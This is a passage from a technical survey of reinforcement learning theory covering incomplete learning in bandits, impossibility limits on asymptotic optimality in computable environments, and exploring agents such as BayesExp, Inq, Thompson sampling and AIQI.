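The Gittins index helps explain why a known arm is not essential. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between the payment and the chance to pull the arm. For independent arms and geometric discounting, a policy is optimal exactly when it always pulls the arm with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (2025) presents this theorem as a general design principle. In the example above, the uncertain arm's index is above 1/2 when failures lead by one and below 1/2 when they lead by two.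 An arm's index stays the same until the agent pulls that arm again. So if bad luck pushes the best arm's index below another arm's true average reward, the other arm's index may stay above it forever.

The problem can also arise when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) consider a seller who knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, the probability is 1/2 in both cases, so sales at that price provide no information about which formula is correct. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, a price of 1 maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who looks only one customer ahead will then charge 1 forever and earn an average of 0.50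 per customer, when the best price would earn 0.54 in the first case or 0.53 in the second. Harrison and colleagues credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that prices can settle at such a point even under the optimal policy, and remark that discounting is crucial to that result.

Incomplete learning need not occur if every arm carries information about the others. Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, study arms whose average rewards are each a known constant plus a known multiple of a single unknown number Z. If none of the multiples is zero, the agent learns Z whichever arms it pulls, and with probability 1 the optimal policy settles on the best arm, even with a fixed discount factor. If an arm's multiple is zero, it works like the known arm above, and incomplete learning is possible again. Exploration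 can even be unnecessary, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits*, characterise exactly when an algorithm that only exploits succeeds in the long run, for any finite set of possible reward functions.

An agent can learn about every arm and still act badly. Kelly's *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One* considers independent arms that pay 1 or 0 and have the same prior. As γ tends to 1, the optimal policy approaches the rule of pulling the arm with the fewest failures. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, cites this work as proof that learning is complete without discounting. The rule keeps returning to every arm that sometimes fails. But suppose one arm pays with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/2. The first fails once every three pulls on average and the second once every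 two, so keeping their failures equal means spending 40% of the time on the worse arm, forever. An agent with a fixed γ close to 1 follows the rule only early on and then settles on one arm.

### Learnability as the discount factor tends to 1

We can also define success by considering a separate agent for each discount factor γ and letting γ tend to 1. The regret of a policy π in an environment ν is V∗(ν, start) − V(π, ν, start), the amount by which its value from the first step falls short of the optimal value. A class of environments is learnable if there is a choice of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1.

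If a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it, for any prior that gives every environment positive weight. The proof uses the same inequality as the self-optimizing theorem, applied at the start:

w(μ) × regret of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ the average regret of any other policy, using the prior weights.

The right-hand side tends to 0 if the other policies learn the class. Every policy starts from the empty history, so there is no need to choose whose history to use. The weight w(μ) is fixed, so there is no posterior weight to track.

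The bandit with one uncertain arm is learnable, although every agent with a fixed γ can get stuck in it:

| γ | Lead of failures at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good arm | Regret if the arm is good | Regret if the arm is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.026 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.0045 | 0.023 |
| 0.999 | 8 | 1/256 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 |

The class of environments in which the lever may open at some later date is also learnable. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent never finds the lever if it opens after step 106. But learnability is defined by fixing the opening date first and then letting γ tend to 1. As γ tends to 1, a policy that waits about 1/√(1 − γ) steps before its only attempt will wait past any fixed date, and the wait takes up a vanishing share of the discount weight. Orseau's argument instead fixes the agent first and then the opening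 date.

All bandit classes are learnable, and so are classes of finite-state environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, even if it can't observe the state directly. Traps can make a class unlearnable. Suppose that in one environment, going left at the first step leads to a reward of 1 forever and going right leads to 0 forever, and that in a second environment it is the other way round. A policy that goes left with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The two always add up to 1, whatever γ is, so they cannot both tend to 0. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and patience does not help. (If going right were the trap in both environments, the agent could simply go left, so traps are harmful to learnability only when the environments disagree about where they are.)

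Every policy is asymptotically optimal in this pair of environments. After the first step all policies receive the same rewards, so the gap is 0 even for an agent that has just fallen into the trap. Only regret measured from the start includes the loss from the trap. In the bandit, by contrast, the regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, but for each fixed γ the gap may never close.

The table shows how the Bayes-optimal agent performs in each class. The first two result columns show how far it is from optimal at late times, and the last shows its regret from the start.

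| Model class | Fixed γ | Horizon that grows without limit | γ tends to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bandit arms | May abandon the best arm | Gap tends to 0 | Regret tends to 0 |
| Bandit arms that all depend on one unknown number | Settles on the best arm | Gap tends to 0 | Regret tends to 0 |
| Ergodic finite Markov decision processes | May stay suboptimal | Gap tends to 0 | Regret tends to 0 |
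| Two environments with opposite traps at the first step | Gap is 0 from step 2 | Gap is 0 from step 2 | Regret stays at 1 in at least one, unless the agent randomises |
| All computable environments, with a computable discount function | Stays suboptimal in some | Stays suboptimal in some | Regret does not tend to 0 in all |

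## Limits that hold for every agent

Orseau's proof applies only to Bayes-optimal agents, so some other agent might still succeed in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter dropped the Bayesian assumption and proved three limits for the class of all deterministic computable environments:

1. If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
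2. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the quadratic discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not a program can compute it.

The limits also hold for any larger class, since a larger class only adds environments in which the policy has to succeed. They apply to AIXI if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, which makes it deterministic. AIXI then fails to be strongly optimal, as every deterministic agent does. It also fails to be weakly optimal, but the limits do not explain this failure, because Lattimore and Hutter construct a deterministic policy that is weakly optimal in this class with geometric discounting.

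### A reward that only a long block unlocks

The proof of the first limit starts from an environment μ with two actions, up and down. Up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives reward 0, so the best policy is to go up forever, which has value 1/2. A run of downs is a long block if it uses up more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained at its start. With γ = 0.99, a long block lasts at least 29 steps, no matter when it starts.

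Suppose a deterministic policy makes infinitely many long blocks in μ. At the start of each block, it will earn nothing until a quarter of the discount weight has passed, so its value is at most 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. This is at least 1/8 below the optimal value infinitely often, so the policy is not strongly optimal in μ.

Now suppose the policy makes only finitely many, so that after some step T it never starts another. Let ν be an environment identical to μ before T. From T on, up still pays 1/2 and down still pays 0 until a long block is completed. The down that completes the block and every later down pay 1. The policy receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never completes a block and never earns more than 1/2 per step. With γ = 0.99, a policy that switched permanently to down would earn nothing for 28 steps and 1 per step from then on, which is worth 0.755. In general the switch is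 worth at least 3/4, so the gap in ν is at least 1/4 at every step from T on.

Unlike Orseau's proof, this one uses no prior or mixture. It also applies to uncomputable policies, because the program for ν only has to contain the number T and detect a long block. Detecting a long block requires a computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter think some uncomputable discount functions probably allow a strongly optimal policy, but they expect these functions to be pathological.

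The argument does not rule out weak optimality. A policy can start a 29-step block at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a block unlocks the reward. This policy soon finds the reward in ν, and its average gap in μ tends to 0, as it did for the agent that pulled the right lever at powers of two in the barren environment.

### An environment that pays for the other action

The second limit has a much shorter proof. If a program can compute the policy π, another program can use it to compute the action π would take after any history, then give reward 0 for that action and 1 for any other. This second program defines a deterministic computable environment in which π always receives reward 0, although a value of 1 is always achievable. The gap between the optimal value and π's value is therefore 1 at every step, whatever the discount function.

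A learning program that takes its random numbers from a seeded generator also counts as deterministic here, since another program can reproduce the numbers. This argument does not apply to AIXI, because no program can compute its actions, but it does apply to all of AIXI's computable approximations.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to truly random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. A small change to the construction shows that it cannot, provided that another program can calculate the probability of each of its actions. If there are two actions, the environment can calculate one action's probability to within 0.01 and give a reward of 1 for whichever action appears less likely. At each step, the agent then receives the reward with probability at most 0.51, while the best policy always receives it, so the gap in expected reward is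 always at least 0.49.

This limit matters more in practice if the world is adversarial. The proof uses an environment that is about as complex as the policy and works against that particular policy. Lattimore and Hutter argue that the world is generally not adversarial in this way, but note that an environment containing another learner could lead to an arms race in complexity.

The limit also depends on the size of the class. If all the environments in a class are computable and a program can list them, then a program with a random number generator can carry out Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy for that class. The finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards form one such class. No program can list all the computable environments and nothing else, so the method does not extend to the full class. Leike shows that the full class still has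 a weakly optimal policy that is limit-computable, a slightly weaker condition than computable, if the effective horizon grows slowly enough. The reflective oracle described earlier is also limit-computable.

### When exploring takes as long as the agent has lived

Quadratic discounting helped the Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic Markov decision processes because an experiment of fixed length takes up a smaller and smaller share of a growing horizon. In the proof of the third limit, however, the length of the necessary experiment grows with the horizon.

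Half of the weight left at step t falls between steps t and 2t, so a long block is now a run of down actions from some step t to step 2t. In the new μ, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4.

During the first half of a long block, at least a quarter of the remaining weight still falls inside the block. Each down action loses 1/4, so the gap is at least about 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. These steps make up a quarter of the steps up to 2t, so the average gap at the end of the block is at least about 1/64. If the policy makes infinitely many long blocks, the average keeps returning to at least that level, so it cannot tend to 0. Spacing the blocks further apart does not change this, because a block's length grows in proportion to its starting time.

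If the policy makes only finitely many, it fails in an environment ν where, from some step T on, a completed long block unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. Switching to down for good earns 1/4 for half of the weight and 1 for the other half, which comes to 5/8. The policy never unlocks the reward, so its value is at most 1/2 and the gap is about 1/8 or more at every late step. (The printed definition of ν swaps the rewards for up and down before the unlocking, but the calculation after it uses the values given here.)

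Down has to give a reward above 0 in this version. If it gave 0, the switch would be worth only 1/2, no more than going up forever.

With quadratic discounting, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal, so AIXI's failure to be weakly optimal is no reason to prefer another deterministic agent.

### A whole effective horizon, again and again

Leike states the necessary condition behind these results: an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon.

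In Leike's example, the first action always gives a reward of ε/2. The second never gives a reward in the environment ν∞. For each k there is also an environment νₖ in which, from step k on, taking the second action Hₜ(ε) times in a row leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. By then a fraction ε of the discount weight remains, so the attempt is worth about ε, twice as much as always taking the first action. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the first action gives 0.05 per step, and taking the second for 230 steps without reward leads to later rewards worth about 0.1.

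A run of 229 steps gives the agent no information, because ν∞ and νₖ produce the same percepts until the last step. A complete run rules out only the environments whose reward was already available when the run began, so one is not enough. An agent that stops making complete runs has a permanent gap of about ε/2 in some νₖ.

The condition applies for every ε. With ε = 0.01, the run takes 459 steps, and omitting it leaves a gap of about 0.005. So even with geometric discounting, where the horizon for each ε is constant, the agent's explorations must get longer without limit for the gap to vanish. An agent that accepts a fixed tolerance, like the one Kim and Lee describe, can ignore rewards that only become available once the remaining weight has fallen to that tolerance.

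How often an agent can explore in this way without losing too much reward depends on how long the explorations are compared with its age. Lattimore and Hutter expected their third limit to extend to other discount functions whose horizon grows as fast as time, though they thought the proof would be messy. *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, by Lattimore, proves the general form, which Leike restates. For a deterministic policy to be weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, the effective horizon Hₜ(ε) must grow more slowly than time, so that Hₜ(ε)/t tends to 0 for every ε.

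Geometric and subgeometric discounting meet this condition, but power discounting does not, because its horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age.

Dropping the discount function does not remove these limits. One can instead sum rewards without discounting and allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Lattimore and Hutter report that all their negative results still hold in that setting, but that their positive result for geometric discounting is lost.

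### What randomness changes

The first and third limits and Lattimore's general form apply only to deterministic policies. The results below are for the class of all computable environments, with a computable discount function.

| Test | Deterministic policies | Random policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Impossible | Possible if the effective horizon is bounded |
| In mean | Impossible | Possible with any discount function |
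| Weak | Possible with geometric discounting; impossible unless the horizon grows more slowly than time | Possible with geometric discounting; the proofs above do not exclude it for faster-growing horizons |
| Weak, if a program can compute the policy | Impossible | Impossible |

A random policy can avoid the first limit because its value is an average over its own future choices. When a deterministic policy is about to make a long block, its value is low because it is certain to finish the block. A random policy can make the same block without ever having been likely to finish it.

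With γ = 0.99, the blocks in μ and ν from the first proof are 29 steps long. Suppose an agent goes down at each step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently of its earlier choices, until a block unlocks the reward. The probability that 29 downs in a row start at step t is about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity even over non-overlapping stretches, so the agent almost surely makes infinitely many runs of 29 downs in μ, and finds the reward in ν whatever T is. Yet its gap in μ is never more than half the current probability of going down, which tends to 0. Late enough, the agent will probably go up next even after 28 downs in a row. The policy is therefore strongly optimal in all these environments, but it takes a very long time, since the probability of going down does not fall to 0.1 until step 10²⁹.

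Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, left open whether any random policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that such a policy exists if the horizon is bounded. Their agent decides at every step whether to continue exploring. They explain that its value would plummet infinitely often if it had to finish every long exploration it started.

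Deciding afresh at every step does not work with quadratic discounting, because a block that starts at step 1,000,000 would need a million favourable decisions in a row. The agent could instead commit in advance, starting a block with probability 1/n at each step t = 2ⁿ and always continuing it to step 2t. The expected gap then tends to 0, so the agent is optimal in mean in the environments of the third proof. But it almost surely starts infinitely many blocks, and each raises the average gap back to about 1/64 or more, so the agent is not weakly optimal. Leike and colleagues prove that optimality in mean is possible in all computable environments without any condition on how fast the horizon grows.

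A compromise policy is strongly optimal in every environment that the third proof uses. It divides the block from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ into m equal stages, where m is log₂ n rounded down, and tosses a coin before each stage to decide whether to explore for that stage or give up on the block. The agent completes the block with probability 2^(−m), which is at least 1/n, so it still almost surely completes infinitely many blocks. But it never commits more than about 1/m of its remaining discount weight at once, so its gap in μ tends to 0. Convergence is again extremely slow, since m does not reach 10 until step 2¹⁰²⁴. These environments are only a small part of the full class, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a bounded horizon, so neither result settles whether a random policy can be strongly or weakly optimal in all computable environments when the horizon grows in proportion to time.

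## Agents that explore enough

Some agents learn to act well in every computable environment, as far as the limits above allow. Like AIXI, they use Bayes' rule, but they explore even when another action has a higher expected reward.

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold | Weak optimality | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
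| Inq | At random, more often when there is more to learn | Strong optimality | Horizon is bounded |
| Thompson sampling | Whenever the environment it has drawn calls for it | Optimality in mean | None |
| AIQI | At random, at a fixed rate | Gap eventually stays within ε | Weights shrink at least geometrically |

### BayesExp

Lattimore and Hutter published the forerunner of these agents in 2011, a weakly optimal policy for deterministic environments. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent keeps a list of the environments that fit its history, acts as if the first one were true, and explores in bursts. It removes a deterministic environment from the list after one percept that the environment did not predict. When environments are stochastic, most percepts only change how much weight the agent gives each one, so it needs another way to tell how much it still has to learn.

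BayesExp, which Lattimore defined in 2013, measures this by the entropy of the weights, the sum of w(ν | h) × log₂(1/w(ν | h)) over all environments. The entropy is 0 bits if one environment has all the weight and 1 bit if two share it equally. The expected information gain of a plan is the entropy now minus the expected entropy after the plan. The agent also has a sequence of thresholds εₜ that fall towards 0. At step t it proceeds as follows:

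1. It finds the plan for the next Hₜ(εₜ) steps, one effective horizon, that has the highest expected information gain.
2. If the gain exceeds εₜ, it follows the plan to the end.
3. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and starts again.

With the pessimistic weights for the two levers (0.03 for rich, 0.67 for barren and 0.30 for coin), the entropy is 1.06 bits. The expected information gain is 0 bits from pulling the left lever and 0.38 bits from pulling the right. If γ = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1, BayesExp therefore pulls the right lever for 22 steps, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent never tries it. In the rich environment, 22 rewards of 1 leave practically no weight on the other environments, and from then on the right lever has the higher expected reward.

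Unpredictable percepts can be uninformative. If the agent knows that a fair coin flip determines a lever's reward, it cannot predict the reward, but pulling the lever leaves the weights unchanged. Leike notes that such noise distracts an agent that seeks unpredictable percepts rather than information.

BayesExp does not explore too much, because there is only so much to learn. If the prior has finite entropy, the expected gains from all future exploration add up to at most that entropy. The mixture therefore expects at most about ten phases that each promise more than 0.1 of the 1.06 bits. In the true environment μ, the expected number of phases up to step t is at most

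entropy of the prior / (w(μ) × εₜ).

If the horizon never shrinks, each exploration phase lasts at most Hₜ(εₜ) steps. Exploration then takes up a vanishing share of the agent's time if Hₜ(εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t. Lattimore's theorem that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal assumes this growth condition. If the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed ε, thresholds εₜ that fall slowly enough satisfy the condition. Under quadratic discounting no thresholds satisfy it, because the horizon grows in proportion to t.

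Between exploration phases, the agent expects to gain at most εₜ bits of information from any plan for the next horizon. The mixture's predictions are then nearly correct for every such plan, including those the agent has never carried out, so the Bayes-optimal action is nearly the best one.

In the example of the lever that may open at some later date, the Bayes-optimal agent gave up after a failed pull at step 106. If BayesExp took over then, it would still expect to gain about 0.075 bits from one pull much later, since the lever would have opened by then with probability nearly 1/109. It would try again once the threshold fell below that amount. Each failure lowers the amount still to be learned, but the threshold keeps falling too, so BayesExp always makes another attempt.

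Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, show that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy also gives finite-time guarantees. In a very general class of environments, the combined policy has the best possible worst-case bound on sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which an agent is clearly suboptimal.

### Inq

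BayesExp finishes every exploration phase it starts, so its gap can be large at the start of each phase, and it is not strongly optimal. Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner of Cohen and colleagues, decides at every step whether to explore.

An m-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over m steps. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

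ρ = the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × (the expedition's expected information gain at its start),

where η is a constant. The rest of the time it takes the Bayes-optimal action. For each length m there are m possible starting times, so the upper limits for that length add up to 1/(m(m + 1)). Over all lengths these sum to 1, so the probabilities never exceed 1 in total.

To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it m times in a row. It chooses a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/12 at each step, so it completes one with probability at most 1/144. For five steps the figure is about 1 in 76 billion. (Inq can also take the same actions as part of other expeditions, or because they are Bayes-optimal.)

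Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The proof has four steps:

1. Inq completes a given m-step expedition with probability at least ρᵐ, and then gains at least ρ/η in expected information. Since the total information is finite, the expected sum of ρᵐ⁺¹ over all steps is finite too, at most m × η × (entropy of the prior)/w(μ). So ρ tends to 0 with probability 1.
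2. The upper limit on ρ is fixed for each m, so ρ can tend to 0 only if the expected information gain does. Eventually no m-step plan promises much information.
3. The mixture's predictions then approach the truth for every m-step plan. The squared error in any predicted probability is at most the expected information gain divided by w(μ | h). With a gain of 0.0001 and a weight of 0.01, for example, the error is at most 0.1. The weight w(μ | h) stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the error tends to 0.
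4. A bounded horizon means that some fixed m covers nearly all the discount weight at every age. So the Bayes-optimal action becomes nearly optimal in μ. The total probability of exploring also tends to 0, and the agent's gap with it.

The argument requires a prior with finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues weight each environment ν in proportion to 2^(−(1+δ)K(ν)) for some small δ > 0. This prior favours simple environments slightly more than AIXI's does.

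The theorem is consistent with the result that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal, because Inq acts at random and is never certain to finish an expedition.

If the horizon grows without limit, step 4 fails. The agent's predictions for the next 100 steps, and then the next 1,000, become accurate, but the horizon may lengthen faster than the agent learns about more distant consequences. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

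They had in mind tasks such as conversation or proving theorems, where the agent never returns to the same state. Exploration methods that rely on visiting every state many times don't help there, but expected information gain is still well defined.

### Thompson sampling

BayesExp and Inq seek information even when it could not change what they do. Suppose BayesExp has pulled the right lever once and received 0. That rules out the rich environment, and in the other two, barren and coin, the left lever is at least as good as the right. But the agent keeps pulling the right lever, because it expects another pull to give 0.26 bits of information about which of the two it is in. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and uses it to derive a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality.

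Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores only in ways that would be optimal in some environment. Leike and colleagues adapt it to general environments. At step t the agent draws an environment ρ from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for ρ for Hₜ(εₜ) steps, and then draws again. As before, εₜ falls towards 0.

They prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment μ. Leike explains the result by dividing the environments into three groups:

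- Good environments: their optimal policies are nearly optimal in μ.
- Overoptimistic environments: they promise more reward than any policy can get in μ.
- Overpessimistic environments: they promise less than the best policy gets in μ.

If the agent draws an overoptimistic environment, it receives less reward than that environment predicted, so the environment's posterior weight falls. For example, if the barren environment is true and the agent draws the rich one, it tries the right lever, and the first reward of 0 rules out the rich environment.

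Drawing an overpessimistic environment may provide no evidence. If the rich environment is true and the agent draws the barren one, it stays on the left and receives the reward of 1/2 it expected. But the true environment is itself good and its weight does not tend to 0, so the agent keeps drawing good environments. In this example, it eventually draws the rich one, and the reward of 1 rules out the barren one. The Bayes-optimal agent, by contrast, averages over all three groups before it chooses, so a good environment with a small weight may never affect what it does.

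In environments with chance, a low reward may just be bad luck, so the full proof uses a different argument:

1. As the history grows, the weights settle down, and a finite set of environments holds nearly all of them. These environments come to agree about the results of the agent's own policy.
2. If each has a weight of at least 0.1, the agent draws any given one twice in a row with probability at least 0.01. (Two draws matter because an effective horizon that starts midway through one commitment extends into the next.) Suppose μ and ρ disagreed by 0.2 about the probability of some event under the optimal policy for one of these environments. They would then disagree by at least 0.002 about an event under the agent's own policy. Since that disagreement tends to 0, so does the disagreement about each of the optimal policies.
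3. So the best policy for μ has nearly the same value in ρ. The best policy for ρ is at least as good in ρ, and it has nearly the same value in μ. It is therefore nearly optimal in μ.

The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows. Optimality in mean allows long mistakes, provided their probability tends to 0.

The agent is not strongly optimal, because it keeps to each draw for a whole horizon. In an example from Leike and colleagues, staying at home gives a reward of 1/2 per step. Leaving gives 0 and leads to a room, where returning home and going on both give 0. In one environment, going on never gains anything. In each of the others, it leads to a steady reward of 1 from some step k onwards. If the first environment is the true one, the agent keeps drawing others that it has not yet ruled out, so it leaves home infinitely often. Once in the room, it should turn back, which has value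 γ/2, but it follows the drawn policy and goes on, which has value at most γ²/2. With γ = 0.9, these values are 0.45 and 0.405, so the gap is at least 0.045 infinitely often. Leike expects that drawing afresh at every step would lead to strong optimality under strong assumptions about discounting, but considers it very inefficient.

It is unclear whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues say it is and credit the proof to Leike and colleagues, who in fact left the question open.

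Leike and colleagues also prove that regret per step tends to 0, where regret is the agent's shortfall in total undiscounted reward relative to the best policy from the start. This requires a horizon that grows more slowly than time and an environment in which the loss in value from recovering from past mistakes tends to 0. For example, a mistake might put the agent in a room without reward that takes 10 steps to leave. With γ = 0.9, those steps carry 65% of the remaining discount weight at every time step, so the condition fails. With subgeometric discounting, they carry about 5% at step 10,000, and the share tends to 0.

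### What Thompson sampling costs

A Thompson sampler, which draws one environment at a time, can lose a lot of reward looking for a small improvement. Consider a bandit based on an example from Leike, with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe arm gives a reward of 0.99, and of 100 other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. The prior gives equal weight to each possible position of the best arm. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the safe arm and receives 0.99 per step. The Thompson sampler never pulls it, because some other arm is better in every possible environment. It tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one.

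Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 1 unit of reward compared with always pulling the best arm, while the Thompson sampler loses about 50. Under the prior, the discounted value at the start is 0.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent and about 0.1 for the Thompson sampler. These figures are for a Thompson sampler that makes a new draw after every pull. If it kept each draw for an effective horizon of 44 steps, its search would take about 44 times as long. The Thompson sampler eventually earns 0.01 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent, so it does better on an asymptotic test.

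The loss depends on the prior. AIXI's model class contains the mixture ξ itself, so a designer can give ξ a weight of 0.999 and divide the rest among the other environments as before. The overall mixture is still ξ, so this weight never changes. The agent then follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99.9% of its draws, and a weight closer to 1 can bring its initial value under ξ as close to the maximum as the designer likes. The agent is still asymptotically optimal in mean, because the other draws supply evidence that a purely Bayes-optimal agent would stop collecting, and with enough of that evidence the Bayes-optimal policy also acts well.

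Thompson sampling also did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent in the maze experiments of Aslanides and colleagues, partly because it searched only 6 steps ahead and the dispenser in the sampled environment was often farther away. From the corner of a 10×10 grid, at most 28 of the 100 tiles are within 6 steps. Thompson sampling also acts on one possible dispenser location at a time, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent weighs all of them together and can check unvisited tiles one after another as it moves.

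Cohen and colleagues later compared Thompson sampling with BayesExp and Inq using the same software, with 50 runs and a 6-step search. All three did about equally well on a 10×10 grid. On a 20×20 grid, Inq and BayesExp were again about equal, but Thompson sampling did worse. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to Thompson sampling drawing environments in which the dispenser is out of reach, which leaves the agent moving at random instead of looking for new tiles. The 28 tiles within reach of the corner make up 28% of the smaller grid but only 7% of the larger one. These results are weak evidence about the asymptotic theorems, which assume exact planning.

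### Optimistic agents

Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Hutter with showing that optimism can also lead to asymptotic optimality. An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment that its history has not ruled out. At the two levers, it assumes it is in the rich environment, whatever that environment's weight, and pulls the right lever.

If the list of environments is finite and each one is deterministic, the agent either receives the reward it expects or rules out an environment. The expected reward is at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment. With 100 environments, the agent can rule one out at most 99 times. It cannot fail as AIXI does by leaving an unlikely possibility unchecked, because it checks every possibility that looks better than its current prospects.

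An optimistic agent can fail if its list of environments is infinite. If the right lever may open at any later date, the list always includes an environment in which it opens at the next pull. An agent that always assumed the best case would therefore pull the right lever forever, even if it never opened. One remedy is to add environments to the list gradually, say at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With geometric discounting, the agent then spends about one effective horizon on each optimistic guess that proves wrong, and these periods take up a vanishing share of its time.

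### AIQI

All the agents so far predict percepts and plan with those predictions. AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), from Kim and Lee, instead predicts its own return, the discounted reward it will receive after each possible action. It is the first agent without a model of its environment to be proven near-optimal in general environments.

AIQI predicts its return, which is the reward it will get over the next H steps if it takes a given action now and then behaves as usual. It rounds returns down to a multiple of 1/M, so there are only finitely many possible values, and predicts them with a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and with probability τ it acts at random. It doesn't search through possible futures. As its choices improve, its returns increase and its predictions adjust to match.

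A return is known only after H steps, so a predictor that needed every earlier return would always lack the latest ones. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and gives each one only the returns from every N-th step. By the time a mixture makes its next prediction, its previous return is complete.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance ε, AIQI's gap eventually stays within ε with probability 1 if

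- τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10;
- M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ));
- at most a fraction ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight lies beyond H steps;
- N ≥ H + ln(ε/5)/ln γ.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can act at random once in 1,000 steps, distinguish 1,000 levels of return, look 66 steps ahead and use 104 mixtures.

Because τ never falls, every sequence of actions keeps a positive probability. The predictions therefore become accurate even after actions that the agent would not normally choose, so it eventually takes nearly the best action at each step, given how it will behave later. Kim and Lee then bound the total gap by adding up the small losses from each step. The total has five sources, each at most ε/5: prediction errors, rounding, rewards beyond H, random actions, and everything beyond the N − H + 1 steps they sum over.

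The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. In the example, it relies on sequences of up to 39 actions. With two actions to choose from, random choices alone produce a given 39-action sequence with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹².

AIQI finds the late-opening lever because it never stops trying it. With τ = 0.001, it pulls the right lever at random about once in 2,000 steps. If the lever never opens, these pulls reduce reward by an average of 0.00025 per step. AIXI would eventually stop trying the lever because its expected gain would fall below even this small loss. AIQI keeps incurring the loss, so its gap from the optimal value does not tend to 0, and the guarantee holds only up to ε.

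AIQI also needs a stronger assumption than AIXI. Its class of return-predictors must contain the true distribution of its own returns, but that distribution depends on its policy, which in turn depends on the predictors. This is another grain-of-truth problem, and Kim and Lee solve it with a reflective oracle.

### Near Bayes-optimality

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI's value under the mixture ξ eventually stays within ε of the maximum. AIQI therefore nearly matches AIXI on the value that AIXI is defined to maximize, and it also meets an asymptotic optimality criterion that AIXI does not.

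This is possible because both of AIQI's results concern histories AIQI has produced. The inequality behind the self-optimizing theorem shows that a policy's gap under ξ is at most the weighted average of its gaps in the separate environments. If the gap eventually stays within ε in every environment, it does so under ξ too. After such a history, the Bayes-optimal action would also be nearly optimal in the true environment, because AIQI's exploration has already provided enough evidence, which AIXI's history lacks. The comparison also leaves out the reward AIQI gave up earlier.

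The converse does not hold. If an environment has a posterior weight of one in a million, a gap of 1/2 there adds only 0.0000005 to the gap under ξ. AIXI can have a gap of 1/2 in the true environment even though it has no gap under ξ.

When AIQI learns from another policy's history, it has a weakness that AIXI lacks. In a simplified version of an example from Kim and Lee, each episode has two steps and ends with a reward. Choosing action 1 twice gives 1, choosing it only at the first step gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. Suppose the other policy, after starting with action 1, chooses it again only 15% of the time. AIQI then learns that starting with action 1 gives an average reward of 0.15, so it prefers to start with another action. A Bayes-optimal agent that has learned the rules from the same history can work out that choosing action 1 twice gives 1.

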